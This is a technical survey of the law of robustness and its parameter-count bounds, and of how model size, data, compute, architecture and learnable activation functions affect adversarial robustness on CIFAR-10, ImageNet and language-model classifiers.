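One neuron per training point is also enough. Random points in many dimensions are almost perpendicular to one another, so the neuron 10 · max(0, xᵢ·x − 0.9) outputs 1 at the training point xᵢ and 0 at all the others. Multiplying each point's neuron by the point's label and adding the results fits the whole training set with a Lipschitz constant of about 10. Bubeck and colleagues proved only weaker versions of the conjectured lower bound, including the case where the number of training points n is about as large as the dimension d.

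### The general theorem

*A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) proved a similar result for almost any kind of model, including deep networks, by counting parameters instead of neurons. The theorem has three main assumptions.

The labels must be noisy, meaning that the input does not fully determine the label. Let v be the average variance of the label given the input. The best possible predictor has an expected squared error of v, so a model whose training error is v − τ has fitted some of the noise.

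The inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, which means that every slowly changing function gives almost the same output on almost all of them. For a function f with Lipschitz constant L,

$$P\big(|f(x)-\mathbb{E}f|\ge t\big)\le 2\exp\left(-\frac{d\,t^2}{2cL^2}\right)$$

where c depends on the distribution. With L = c = 1 and the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, a typical deviation from the average would be about 1/√3072, or 0.018. Points spread evenly over a sphere satisfy isoperimetry, as do suitably scaled Gaussian points. The theorem also allows a mixture of such distributions, for example one per class.

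Finally, the model must have p parameters of limited size, and a small change in the parameters must change the function only slightly. If all three conditions hold, then with high probability every function in the class that fits the data to within v − τ satisfies

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\ \ge\ C\,\frac{\tau}{\sqrt{v}}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

up to logarithmic factors, where C is a constant. With about n parameters, the Lipschitz constant must be of order √d. Bringing it down to order 1 takes about nd parameters.

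### Counting the functions

The proof is easiest to follow when each label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Suppose a function f with Lipschitz constant L is chosen before anyone sees the data. To fit the labels, f must output +1 on about half the inputs and −1 on the rest. But isoperimetry implies that f's outputs are usually close to their average, so at least one of these two outputs has probability at most about exp(−d/L²). Because the inputs are independent, the probability that f fits all n labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²).

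If the class contains N such functions, the chance that any of them fits is at most N · exp(−nd/L²), which is tiny unless log N is at least about nd/L².

A network can compute infinitely many functions, but nearby parameter settings give almost the same function, so it is enough to count the points on a fine grid of settings. If each of the p parameters lies between −1 and 1 and the grid spacing is 0.001, each parameter has about 2,000 possible values. The grid then has N = 2000ᵖ points, and log N is about 7.6p. Substituting this into the condition on log N gives L ≥ √(nd/p), ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

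Bubeck and Sellke showed that when labels are only partly random, f must correlate with the noise if its training error is below the noise level. They then used the same counting argument to bound how many functions can do this.

The theorem is nearly the best possible. Bubeck and Sellke gave a function with n(d + 1) parameters that fits every label with a Lipschitz constant of order 1. The function has a smooth bump at each training point, with height equal to the label, and its parameters are the coordinates and labels of the training set.

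This function would be useless as a classifier, because each bump falls to zero before it reaches the next training point. On the theorem's random data, a new point almost always lies outside every bump, so the output is zero. A function can therefore fit its training data perfectly, have a small Lipschitz constant and still fail on almost every new example.

### The numbers for CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 colour values each, so nd, the number of colour values in the whole training set, is about 154 million. The table compares nd with the parameter counts of three networks. Each convolutional weight counts once, however many image positions it applies to, so the usual parameter counts are the right ones. The third column leaves out constants, logarithms and the noise factor.

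| Network | Parameters (p) | √(nd/p) for d = 3,072 | √(nd/p) for d = 40 | Dimension at which nd = p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11 million | 3.7 | 0.43 | 220 |
| WRN-28-10 | 36.5 million | 2.1 | 0.23 | 730 |
| WRN-70-16 | 267 million | 0.76 | 0.09 | 5,340 |

When d is the full pixel dimension, only WRN-70-16 has more than nd parameters. This does not show that the two smaller networks are too small to be robust or that WRN-70-16 is large enough.

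Adding two activation parameters to ResNet-18 lowers √(nd/p) by less than one part in ten million, while moving to WRN-28-10 lowers it by 45%. Yet in Dai and colleagues' experiments with generated images, the first change raised robust accuracy by 4.54 points and the second by 5.60. The two activation parameters therefore improved robust accuracy without noticeably relaxing this bound.

The bound also doesn't match the effect of extra data. With six million generated images, nd rises to about 18.6 billion, and √(nd/p) for ResNet-18 rises from 3.7 to 41. Generated images improve robustness, but they should make it harder to achieve if the bound were what limited these networks. The likely explanation is that a network trained on so many images no longer fits the noise in its labels, and the theorem applies only to networks that do. Besides, a classifier labelled the generated images, and if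 it always gives the same image the same label, those labels contain no noise in the theorem's sense.

Bubeck and Sellke pointed out that stopping training once the error reaches the noise level could avoid the bound, citing early-stopping experiments by Rice and colleagues. Most of the best results on CIFAR-10 use early stopping or some other protection against overfitting. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, ResNet-18 also failed to fit some of its altered training images. So it is doubtful that the theorem applies to the networks at the top of the leaderboard.

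### How small the Lipschitz constant has to be

The figure of nd parameters applies to a Lipschitz constant of order 1, but resisting the usual attack on CIFAR-10 may not require a constant that small.

Bubeck and Sellke state isoperimetry for cubes whose longest diagonal has length 1. If the images are scaled to fit such a cube, changing every colour value by 8/255 of its range moves an image a distance of 8/255, or 0.031. If the correct outputs are +1 and −1, the attacker has to change the output by 1 to reach the decision boundary. A function with a Lipschitz constant below 255/8, or about 32, cannot change by 1 over that distance.

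Allowing a Lipschitz constant of 32 reduces the number of parameters given by the expression √(nd/p) from 154 million to 154 million divided by 32², or about 150,000. ResNet-18 has more than 70 times as many. This calculation also ignores constant factors, so 150,000 is not a real threshold. But it is enough to show that having fewer than nd parameters does not necessarily make ResNet-18 too small to resist an attack of this size.

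The theorem also measures distance differently from the usual attack. It uses Euclidean distance, while the attack limits the largest change to any colour value. Bubeck and Sellke expected a version of their law to hold for the attack's measure but did not prove it.

### Effective dimension and constants

Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to have similar colours, so photographs probably lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of possible pixel values. Bubeck and Sellke hoped that the theorem would hold with this effective dimension in place of d, and proved it for certain positively curved surfaces. They cited estimates of the effective dimension of slightly more than 10 for MNIST and about 40 for ImageNet.

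A simple check suggests that the pixel count is too large a value for d/c on CIFAR-10. On the scale used above, an image's average brightness has a Lipschitz constant of 1. If isoperimetry held with d = 3,072 and c = 1, average brightness would vary by only about 2% of its range between images. It varies much more than that in photographs, even within one class. If a variation of 10% is typical, d/c can be no more than a few hundred.

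With an effective dimension of 40, nd for CIFAR-10 is only 2 million, and all three networks in the table have several times that many parameters. The threshold for ImageNet is just as uncertain. Bubeck and Sellke assumed an effective dimension a couple of orders of magnitude below the pixel count, which gave a threshold of 10 to 100 billion parameters. They suggested that robust ImageNet models might not exist yet because networks were too small, but warned that such comparisons were highly speculative. An effective dimension of 40 lowers the threshold to about 560 million, which was already within the range of robustly trained networks at the time.

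The constants matter even more. Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, gives a version of the bound with every constant written out:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\ \ge\ \frac{\tau}{512}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{c\,Q}}$$

Here Q is p multiplied by a logarithm of at least 3.8, plus a small term for the probability of failure. With the most favourable values, τ = c = 1, and the full 3,072 dimensions, the right-hand side for CIFAR-10 exceeds 1 only if the model has fewer than about 150 parameters. Peter did not try to optimise the constants, so the true threshold may be far higher, but nobody has proved that a network needs 154 million parameters to fit CIFAR-10 smoothly. The proof establishes how the requirement grows with n and d, but provides very little information about its size for a particular dataset.

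Peter also relaxed several of the original assumptions. The law holds for networks with several outputs, such as the ten class scores on CIFAR-10, and for inputs that concentrate less tightly than isoperimetry requires. For a mixture of distributions, the bound can use the average of their constants instead of the worst one. The dependence on nd/p stays the same in these extensions.

### Hiding information in an activation function

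The theorem assumes a limit on the size of the parameters because one enormous number can encode as much information as many ordinary ones. Bubeck and Sellke showed this with a three-layer network that has one adjustable parameter and a strange activation function.

The proof divides the sphere into 2ᵈ regions by the signs of the coordinates. There are 2 to the power 2ᵈ ways to label these regions with +1 and −1. For each labelling, the proof constructs a function that matches it almost everywhere and has a Lipschitz constant of order d^1.5. It then places all these functions in different stretches of one activation function, and the adjustable parameter selects the stretch. Given random training points, some value of the parameter fits at least three quarters of the labels.

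With d = 20, the construction can handle about 10,000 training points. With one parameter, the law would require a Lipschitz constant of about √(10,000 × 20), or 450, while d^1.5 is only 89 (again leaving out constants). But the parameter has to select one of 2^1,048,576 functions, so it takes about a million binary digits to write down. A more compact version still needs roughly one binary digit per training label, so the parameter in effect contains the labels.

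Two activation parameters could in principle be worth millions of weights, but not in the networks of Dai and colleagues. Computers usually store a parameter in 32 binary digits during training, so the 11 million weights of ResNet-18 take up 352 million binary digits. In the counting argument, the two extra parameters add at most 64 to that total. This limit holds for any activation function whose formula researchers fix before they see the data.

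Trying several activation functions and keeping the best adds just as little. Choosing among seven multiplies the number of functions available to the network by seven, which adds fewer than three bits.

The limit on weight size is unnecessary for two-layer ReLU networks. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, proved the conjecture of Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj for every piecewise-linear activation function, up to a logarithmic factor.

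The proof relies on the kinks between the pieces. Each ReLU unit produces a kink along a flat surface in the input space. On most of that surface, no other unit has a kink, so nothing can cancel the sudden change in slope. A function with a Lipschitz constant of L can change slope by at most 2L, so each unit's contribution is limited even if its weights are huge.

In Shmalo's bound, an activation function with K straight pieces makes each neuron count as K − 1 ReLU neurons. PReLU has two pieces whatever its learnable slope, so it counts the same as ReLU. With a nine-piece activation function, each neuron would count as eight ReLU neurons, which would lower the bound by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. Adding pieces can therefore lower the bound just as adding width does, but this does not guarantee that a network can reach the new bound.

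This argument does not apply to smooth activation functions. Two SiLU units with almost identical inputs and very large opposite weights can add up to a function with a small Lipschitz constant, so a small constant does not bound the weights. Bubeck and Sellke's theorem covers smooth activation functions when the weights are bounded, but whether the two-layer law holds for them with unbounded weights is still open in most cases.

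### Richness of the function class, and depth

Two years before the general law, Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019) reached the same quantity, nd, by a different method in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*. They measured capacity by VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of functions can label in every possible way.

Gao and colleagues proved that a class of functions must have a VC dimension at least of order nd to robustly fit any n points whose neighbourhoods do not overlap. Robustly fitting the points means that, for every choice of labels, the class contains a function that gives the correct label throughout each neighbourhood. A four-layer network with a VC dimension of order n log n is enough to fit the points alone.

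This result does not require noise or isoperimetry, but it applies to a function class that can fit every arrangement of points with every labelling, including random ones. A network for CIFAR-10 only needs to fit one set of photographs whose labels follow patterns, and a much smaller class might be enough for that.

VC dimension also depends on depth. For ReLU networks, it is at most of order HW log W, where H is the number of layers and W the number of parameters. ResNet-18 has 18 layers and 11 million parameters, so HW is about 200 million. The result of Gao and colleagues does not rule out ResNet-18, even at the full pixel dimension, if we ignore constants and the logarithm.

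In its basic form, Bubeck and Sellke's bound for deep networks says that the Lipschitz constant is at least of order √(nd/(Dp)) for a network with D layers. The D comes from allowing for the possibility that the layers amplify one another's outputs exponentially. If training keeps that amplification moderate, the dependence on depth almost disappears. So although a larger D lowers the bound, the theorem offers little support for the deep and narrow designs that did well in the architecture searches, and Bubeck and Sellke left the role of depth open.

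### Data that do not satisfy isoperimetry

In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023) dropped the assumption about the inputs and required only that they lie within a ball of radius 1. The bound is then √(n/p), without the factor d. It applies to many ways of measuring distance, including the largest change to any colour value. They concluded that about n parameters may be enough for a smooth fit, and noted that models with about a million parameters can robustly fit the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10.

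A weaker lower bound leaves open the possibility that fewer parameters are enough, but does not prove it. For data that satisfy isoperimetry, the stronger requirement of about nd parameters still holds.

The new bound is also uninformative for most networks in use. Two points in a ball of radius 1 are at most 2 apart, so any function that outputs +1 at one and −1 at the other has a Lipschitz constant of at least 1. Once p exceeds n, √(n/p) is less than 1, so it is weaker than this simple bound. As Peter notes, the same paper shows that any fit below the noise level, smooth or not, needs about nτ² parameters. So no one has yet proved that, for arbitrary data, a smooth fit needs many more parameters than an ordinary one.

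Wu, Huang and Zhang also proved that the Lipschitz constant is at least of order n^(1/d), no matter how many parameters the model has. With enough data, some neighbouring training points with different noisy labels are so close together that a model fitting them must change steeply between them. For CIFAR-10 at its full pixel dimension, n^(1/d) is only 1.004, so this crowding does not prevent a small Lipschitz constant. It would matter only if n were exponentially large in d.

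### From smooth functions to classifiers

The Lipschitz constant is an awkward measure of a classifier's robustness, because multiplying all of a network's output scores by ten multiplies the constant by ten without changing any classification. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced it with the average distance from an input to the decision boundary, which they call class stability.

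They proved that if a classifier fits its training data better than the best achievable error rate, its stability is at most of order √(p/(nd)), plus a small term that shrinks as d grows. Here p is the logarithm of the number of classifiers in the class. Keeping this average distance from shrinking as d grows again takes about nd parameters. This result assumes isoperimetry and mild conditions on the shape of the decision regions. Without those conditions, they proved only that about n√d parameters are needed, which is 2.8 million for CIFAR-10.

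von Berg and colleagues also trained fully connected and convolutional networks of different widths until they fitted at least 99% of the training images. Stability rose with width on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their experiments used ordinary training, and the fully connected networks reached only about 50% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, so they reveal little about adversarially trained networks. The largest of these had eight hidden layers of 2,048 units and about 36 million weights, less than a quarter of nd, yet the gains in stability were already levelling off. von Berg and colleagues attributed this to the networks approaching the best classifier of their type. If so, something other than the parameter bound was limiting them.

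The average distance to the boundary can also be large when robust accuracy is low. For example, if half the images are very far from the boundary and half are right beside it, the average is large, but an attacker can change half the classifications.

### Training data and new images

All these lower bounds concern the fit to training data, but robust accuracy is measured on new images. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) connects the two with a short argument. An attacker who can move each input by ρ can change the output by at most Lρ, where L is again the Lipschitz constant. If the ordinary squared training error is e, the error under attack is therefore at most (√e + Lρ)². On new data, no function can have an expected error below the noise level v.

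Suppose the labels are coin flips, so v = 1, and a smooth function fits them with a training error of 0.25. If Lρ = 0.1, its training error under attack is at most (0.5 + 0.1)² = 0.36, while its expected error on new data is at least 1. The function is therefore robust on the training set but predicts new labels no better than guessing. This gap resembles the robust overfitting that Rice and colleagues observed, although their networks were trained on real labels.

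The law is an odd basis for claiming that robust networks must be large. It gives the number of parameters a network needs to fit noise in the labels smoothly, and fitting that noise does not improve accuracy on new images. The requirement would not apply to a network that learned only the real pattern in the labels.

More and colleagues then derived a lower bound on L for functions with a small error under attack. The bound depends on the attack radius and the amount of data but not directly on the number of parameters, which they say enters only with further assumptions such as isoperimetry. For CIFAR-10 at full dimension, the bound is almost certainly uninformative, because it is positive only if τ, which is at most 1, exceeds a constant multiple of n^(−1/d), and n^(−1/d) is 0.996.

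### Enough parameters do not make a network robust

The law of robustness shows only that a network below a certain size cannot fit the data smoothly. It does not show that larger networks will be more robust, though people often cite it as a reason to expect this. Wu, Huang and Zhang say of their own bound that a large parameter count is necessary but not sufficient.

Two models with the same number of parameters can differ greatly in robustness. As Peter recounts, Bombari and colleagues (2023) studied two simplified kinds of network. The first was a random-features model, in which the first layer keeps its random starting weights and only the last layer learns. It stayed sensitive to small input changes however many parameters it had. The second, which approximates a network whose weights barely move during training, became robust at about nd parameters when it used a suitable symmetric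 activation function.

Gao and colleagues proved the best guarantee that adversarial training finds a robust solution. If a network is wide enough, training brings its loss under the chosen attack close to the lowest worst-case loss available near its starting weights. But the required width grows with the sixteenth power of the number of layers. For 28 layers, that factor alone is about 10²³, while the widest stage of WRN-28-10 has 640 channels. The guarantee covers only the training images and the attack used in training. The proof also assumes that a suitable robust function exists, and the network may need a width exponential in the input dimension to have one near its starting weights.

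Small networks can fail for reasons unrelated to the law. Bubeck and Sellke compared their theorem with the MNIST experiments of Mądry and colleagues, in which robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters. Using an effective dimension between 15 and 150, they estimated from the law that 1 to 10 million parameters would be needed. They called this prediction far from perfect, but much more accurate than the classical rule of one parameter per equation, which suggests about 10,000. Pruning experiments by Ye and colleagues weaken even this support for the law. Their small MNIST network was robust when pruned from a larger one but not when trained from scratch. The law cannot explain this difference because it applies equally to every function that an architecture can compute.

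The law applies to pruned networks too. Bubeck and Sellke showed that for a network with only s non-zero weights, s replaces p in the bound, apart from a factor logarithmic in the original size. The law also applies to distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a large one, because the small network can only learn functions that its own parameters can represent.

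## How much model size matters once data and compute are counted

The theorems give no usable minimum size for a robust network, so the evidence for large networks comes from experiments. Most of these experiments trained every network on the same images for the same number of steps, which gave larger networks more compute because each step takes more arithmetic. On CIFAR-10, much of the larger networks' apparent advantage disappears when a smaller network gets the same compute and enough new images to make use of it.

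### Larger networks and longer training

Extra compute can go into a larger network or longer training. Rice and colleagues separated the two by training WRNs of many widths on CIFAR-10, each well past its peak robust accuracy. Robust overfitting occurred at every width, but wider networks reached a higher peak. With only 50,000 training images, extra compute was therefore better used on a larger network than on longer training, which may partly explain why early studies favoured size.

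Adding data helped more than enlarging the model. With early stopping, ResNet-18 reached 53.3% accuracy against ten-step PGD and WRN-28-10 reached 56.8%. Adding 500,000 photographs labelled by a separate classifier raised ResNet-18 to 59.8%. The 59.8% is probably too high, because accuracy fluctuated by several points late in training and Rice and colleagues used the test images to pick the peak.

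Generated images gave compute a second use, which was to continue training on new images instead of repeating old ones. Large networks still performed better. The table gives RobustBench scores from three projects: *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) in the top row, *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* in the middle, and the 2023 work of Wang, Pang and colleagues at the bottom.

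| Generated images | ResNet-18 | WRN-28-10 | WRN-70-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 56.66% | 60.73% | 64.20% |
| 100 million | 58.50% | 63.38% | 66.10% |
| 20 million (WRN-28-10) or 50 million (WRN-70-16), from a newer generator | – | 67.31% | 70.69% |

Going from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16 adds 2.7 to 3.5 points in each row, so generated images did not make size irrelevant. But WRN-70-16 has 7.3 times as many parameters and needs about 7.3 times as much compute per image, and we can't tell from these comparisons how WRN-28-10 would have done with that much compute.

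### A scaling law for adversarial training

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) addressed this question with a scaling law, a formula that predicts a network's loss from its size and training data. They trained eight WRNs with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images, and almost never showed a network the same image twice. All the networks used SiLU activations and were trained using TRADES with ten-step PGD.

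They also varied image quality by using seven versions of their generators. They measured quality by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero for a perfect match. Their worst images had an FID of 35.54 and their best 1.65.

By their count, one training step costs as much as 27 forward passes through the network, compared with about 3 for an ordinary step. Total compute came out very close to

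$$\text{operations} = 7822 \times N \times D$$

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of images seen in training. For language models the usual constant is 6. Besides the attack, the difference comes from convolution, which applies each weight at many positions in the image (about 146 on average in a WRN).

Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the loss in three ways. The simplest formula that allows for image quality has three terms. With their published constants and their best images, it is approximately

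$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{7.53}{D^{0.23}} + 0.56$$

The first term is the loss due to limited network size, and the second is the loss due to limited data. The third remains however large the network and dataset become. The main constants come from a fit to 40 runs on the highest-quality images, and the effect of image quality comes from runs on three other datasets. The fitted formula also predicted the losses on two held-out datasets. A 0.01 reduction in loss corresponds to a gain of about 0.75 points in accuracy under 40-step PGD.

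### Dividing the same compute differently

The previous best network was the WRN-70-16 of Wang, Pang and colleagues, with 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack. It was trained on about 100 million images, counting repeats. The table gives the formula's results for four networks trained with the same amount of compute.

| Network | Parameters | Images seen | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Sum |
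|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 36.5 million | 730 million | 0.102 | 0.069 | 0.171 |
| WRN-82-8 | 79 million | 340 million | 0.085 | 0.082 | 0.167 |
| WRN-70-16 | 267 million | 100 million | 0.064 | 0.109 | 0.172 |
| WRN-94-16 | 366 million | 73 million | 0.059 | 0.117 | 0.176 |

If WRN-28-10 and WRN-70-16 each processed 100 million images in training, the formula predicts a lead of 0.039, or about 2.9 points, for the larger network. That is close to the gaps measured in the earlier projects. If the two networks used equal compute instead, the formula predicts no gap.

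The prediction for WRN-28-10 is probably too optimistic. Bartoldson and colleagues found that small networks trained on very large sets of good images did worse than the formula predicted, and they left such runs out of the main fit. The clearest case was WRN-28-4, with 6 million parameters. Small networks do seem to be limited in how much data they can fit, but the size at which this becomes a problem depends on how much data they get.

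Bartoldson and colleagues tested the formula by training WRN-82-8, the size it recommended for this budget. It reached 71.59% under AutoAttack, 0.90 points more than WRN-70-16, with less than a third of the parameters. Some of that gain comes from the data, because WRN-82-8 trained on 300 million different generated images, compared with 50 million for WRN-70-16, and their average quality was slightly higher. By the formula, the better split alone should add about 0.4 points, although the rounded constants make this a rough figure. The result is stronger evidence that WRN-70-16's 267 million parameters were unnecessary than that a smaller network is inherently more robust.

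The best split of compute between parameters and images depends on image quality, and large networks made more sense when the extra images were poor. In one of the three fits, which used the worst images, the best use of ten times the compute was 5.4 times as many parameters and only 1.9 times as many images. In another, which used good images, it was about 3.0 times as many parameters and 3.3 times as many images. The exact size matters little near the best split, since halving the network increases the compute needed for the same loss by only about 10%.

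Size can still help when the budget grows. The largest network, WRN-94-16, was trained on 500 million images and scored 73.71%. That was 2.1 points higher than WRN-82-8, but WRN-94-16 had 4.6 times as many parameters and used more than six times as much compute.

### Why parameters cannot always replace data

According to the formula, a larger network can make up for fewer images, at least within the range of the experiments. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, constructed a problem in which a larger network cannot make up for less data.

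Suppose there are 50,000 training examples, each with 23 coordinates. The first 22 are each +1 or −1 at random, and an unknown rule assigns a label to each of their 4.2 million possible combinations. The last coordinate is a tiny number with the same sign as the label. An ordinary classifier can always be right by using only that sign. An attacker can set the last coordinate to zero, so a robust classifier has to compute the label from the first 22. The training set covers at most 1.2% of the combinations, and the rule can assign either label to each of the rest. Every learning method therefore has a robust accuracy below 51% when averaged over all possible rules.

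In this construction, a robust classifier exists and a large enough network could represent it, but extra parameters don't help because the training data don't contain the information needed to identify it. Photographs are far more regular than the data in this construction, so it can't be used to estimate how much data CIFAR-10 requires.

Prach and Lampert also found that more training data reliably improved proven robustness on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a 100-class version of CIFAR. They used networks whose Lipschitz constant cannot exceed 1, which makes it possible to prove that no small change to an image alters its classification. These networks had enough capacity to fit their training images robustly, but failed on new images. The scores are not comparable with AutoAttack results because the experiments limited image changes by Euclidean distance and used a different kind of network.

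### The predicted ceiling

With unlimited parameters and unlimited perfect images, the formula's loss falls to 0.48, which Bartoldson and colleagues converted into a robust accuracy of about 90%. WRN-94-16 took a little over 10²¹ operations, and they estimated that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time.

This ceiling is a long extrapolation from networks that score below 75%. Another of their fits has a minimum loss of 0.52, which converts to 87% by the same method. With the best images they had, the main formula levels off at about 84%. The ceiling is also based only on WRNs, and another architecture could have a different ceiling.

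To find out why a ceiling should exist, three members of the research group classified the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled WRN-94-16, first as altered by the attack and then in their original form. They classified about 64% of the altered images correctly. Assuming they would have classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%.

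Bartoldson and colleagues concluded that many of the altered images no longer match their labels. They counted an image as valid if one person recognised its class with high confidence, or if at least two of four classifiers (the three people and GPT-4) got it right. That left 727 invalid images. In 39% of these, the attack had changed the image so that the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class, such as dog for a horse. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and human accuracy to 96.46%.

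The people also made mistakes on the original images, though their accuracy was about 25 points higher than on the altered versions. So roughly a third of the human errors probably come from small, blurry photographs that were hard to begin with. Three researchers from one group are a small sample, and the close match between their 90% and the formula's may be partly luck. But the invalid images are still a problem for the benchmark, because a larger network can't recover a class that is no longer visible.

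### Vision transformers and the best CIFAR-10 results

WRNs held the top places on CIFAR-10 for years. In 2025, Wu, Song and colleagues overtook them with a vision transformer (ViT) in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. A ViT cuts an image into small patches, and in each layer every patch can draw on information from all the others.

These networks depended heavily on generated images. The smaller of the two, ViT-B/2, reached 56.9% accuracy against 40-step PGD when it trained on CIFAR-10 alone, and 73.8% when nine tenths of its training images were generated.

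In another of the study's comparisons, with nearly equal compute, the larger network's advantage again disappeared once the smaller one trained for longer. ViT-L/2 has 3.6 times as many parameters as ViT-B/2 and takes about 3.25 times as long per training step. When both trained for 2,000 epochs of 50,000 images each, ViT-L/2 scored 72.17% under AutoAttack and ViT-B/2 scored 71.31%. Training ViT-B/2 for 6,000 epochs raised its score to 72.52% and took slightly less computing time than the ViT-L/2 run.

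ViT-L/2 reached 74.97% after 10,000 epochs. Wu, Song and colleagues didn't train ViT-B/2 with that much compute, so it is unclear how much of this result required the larger network. The table compares the 74.97% with other leading results under AutoAttack.

| Network | Parameters | Different generated images | Activation function | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 50 million | GELU | 74.97% |
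| WRN-94-16 | 366 million | 300 million | SiLU | 73.71% |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 50 million | GELU | 72.52% |
| WRN-82-8 | 79 million | 300 million | SiLU | 71.59% |
| WRN-70-16, redesigned by Peng and colleagues | 267 million | 50 million | SiLU | 71.07% |

GELU, the standard activation function in vision transformers, is smooth and has no learnable parameters, like SiLU.

ViT-L/2 and WRN-94-16 were both trained on about 500 million images, counting repeats. ViT-L/2 did better with fewer parameters and a sixth as many different generated images, although published speeds and operation counts suggest it needs about a third more compute per image. The choice of architecture therefore made a difference of more than a point that parameter count doesn't capture.

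As of April 2026, RobustBench did not list the ViT results. One of its entries, WRN-94-16 with an operation called MeanSparse added after training, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, higher than ViT-L/2. An attack that works around MeanSparse reduced this to 73.10%, below the score of WRN-94-16 without MeanSparse.

### Larger photographs

The evidence on ImageNet is harder to interpret because nobody has separated size from compute as carefully there. According to *VanillaBench*, 29 of 30 robust ImageNet models used no extra training data, so comparisons between them are less likely to confuse size with data. But larger networks are still usually trained with more compute, as in the *RobArch* experiments of Peng and colleagues.

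In 2023, Singh, Croce and Hein trained vision transformers and ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, on ImageNet and achieved the best robust accuracy up to that time. They changed the training procedure and also used a few convolutional layers in place of the layer that cuts the image into patches. The new layers improved robustness to types of attack not used in training. As on CIFAR-10, some of the progress came from changes other than size. Bartoldson and colleagues suggested vision transformers on ImageNet as the next test of whether data and parameters should grow at the same rate.

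*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 pretrained vision models on large photographs. It reported that ten times as many parameters cut the success rate of attacks by 13.4 points, while ten times as much training data cut it by 3.2. These results don't settle the question for adversarial training, because the attacks included random colour changes, geometric masks laid over the image, and artistic renderings of the same object. None of these searches for the worst change within a small limit, and the attacker has no access to the model's gradients.

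The models had also not been adversarially trained. Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned only three networks, all ResNet-50s, on altered images, and they used masks chosen in advance instead of attacks computed against the network as it trained. Their results describe how well large pretrained models cope with visible distortions, but cannot show whether adversarial training needs more parameters. The larger models had also generally trained on more data.

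### Language models

Adversarial training of language models shows a similar split between data and compute. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) adapted models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters to classification tasks such as detecting spam. Their main attack uses gradients to choose ten tokens (words or pieces of words) to add to the end of a text. In each round of adversarial training, they attacked 200 new examples and then trained the model on 1,000 examples, some attacked and some not.

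Size alone did not reliably make models more robust. In one family of models, increasing the parameter count from 124 million to 6.7 billion made the attack on spam detection more successful. Adversarial training helped models of every size, and on several tasks it reduced the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but more compute.

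Howe and colleagues did find that larger models were better at resisting a changed version of the attack they trained on, a benefit that comparing compute on the original attack would miss. After training against adversarial tokens at the end of a text, larger models also resisted tokens inserted nine tenths of the way through, while smaller ones improved slowly or stopped improving. No model reliably resisted tokens inserted at the beginning.

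## Whether the activation gain comes from capacity or from shape and optimisation

Dai and colleagues presented learnable activation functions as a way to add capacity. In PSiLU, PSoftplus and PSSiLU, the functions that helped most, the parameter α adds capacity only in the sense that it raises the parameter count by one. A network with the fixed version of the same function can already compute everything the learnable version can, so the gain from α must come from training. It is still an open question which shapes help training and why.

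### Absorbing α into the weights

PSiLU multiplies its input x by σ(αx), where σ is the sigmoid. Multiplying and dividing by α gives

$$\mathrm{PSiLU}_\alpha(x) = x\,\sigma(\alpha x) = \frac{(\alpha x)\,\sigma(\alpha x)}{\alpha} = \frac{\mathrm{SiLU}(\alpha x)}{\alpha}$$

PSoftplus has the same property directly from its definition:

$$\mathrm{PSoftplus}_\alpha(x) = \frac{\log(1+e^{\alpha x})}{\alpha} = \frac{\mathrm{Softplus}(\alpha x)}{\alpha}$$

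For example, with α = 10 and an input of 0.3, PSiLU outputs 0.3 × σ(3), or 0.286. SiLU outputs 2.86 for an input of 3, and a tenth of that is also 0.286.

Replacing SiLU with PSiLU therefore has the same effect as multiplying every unit's input by α and dividing its output by α. A WRN with SiLU can already do both. Before each activation function, a batch normalisation layer standardises each channel, multiplies it by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. Making the scale and shift ten times as large multiplies the activation function's input by 10, and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 compensates for the larger output. The SiLU network then computes exactly the same function as a PSiLU network with α = 10.

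The argument needs one more step for ResNet-18, because some outputs travel along shortcuts to later blocks without passing through any weights. It still works because Dai and colleagues used the same α in every layer, so the whole shortcut path can carry values ten times as large and each layer that takes input from it can compensate.

In PSSiLU, α again only rescales the input and output, but β does change what a unit can compute. With α = 1,

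$$\mathrm{PSSiLU}_{1,\beta}(x) = \mathrm{SiLU}(x) + \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\,\mathrm{SiLU}(-x)$$

A nonzero β thus lets one unit compute what would otherwise take two SiLU units. PReLU's parameter has a similar effect, since a PReLU unit is a combination of two ReLU units.

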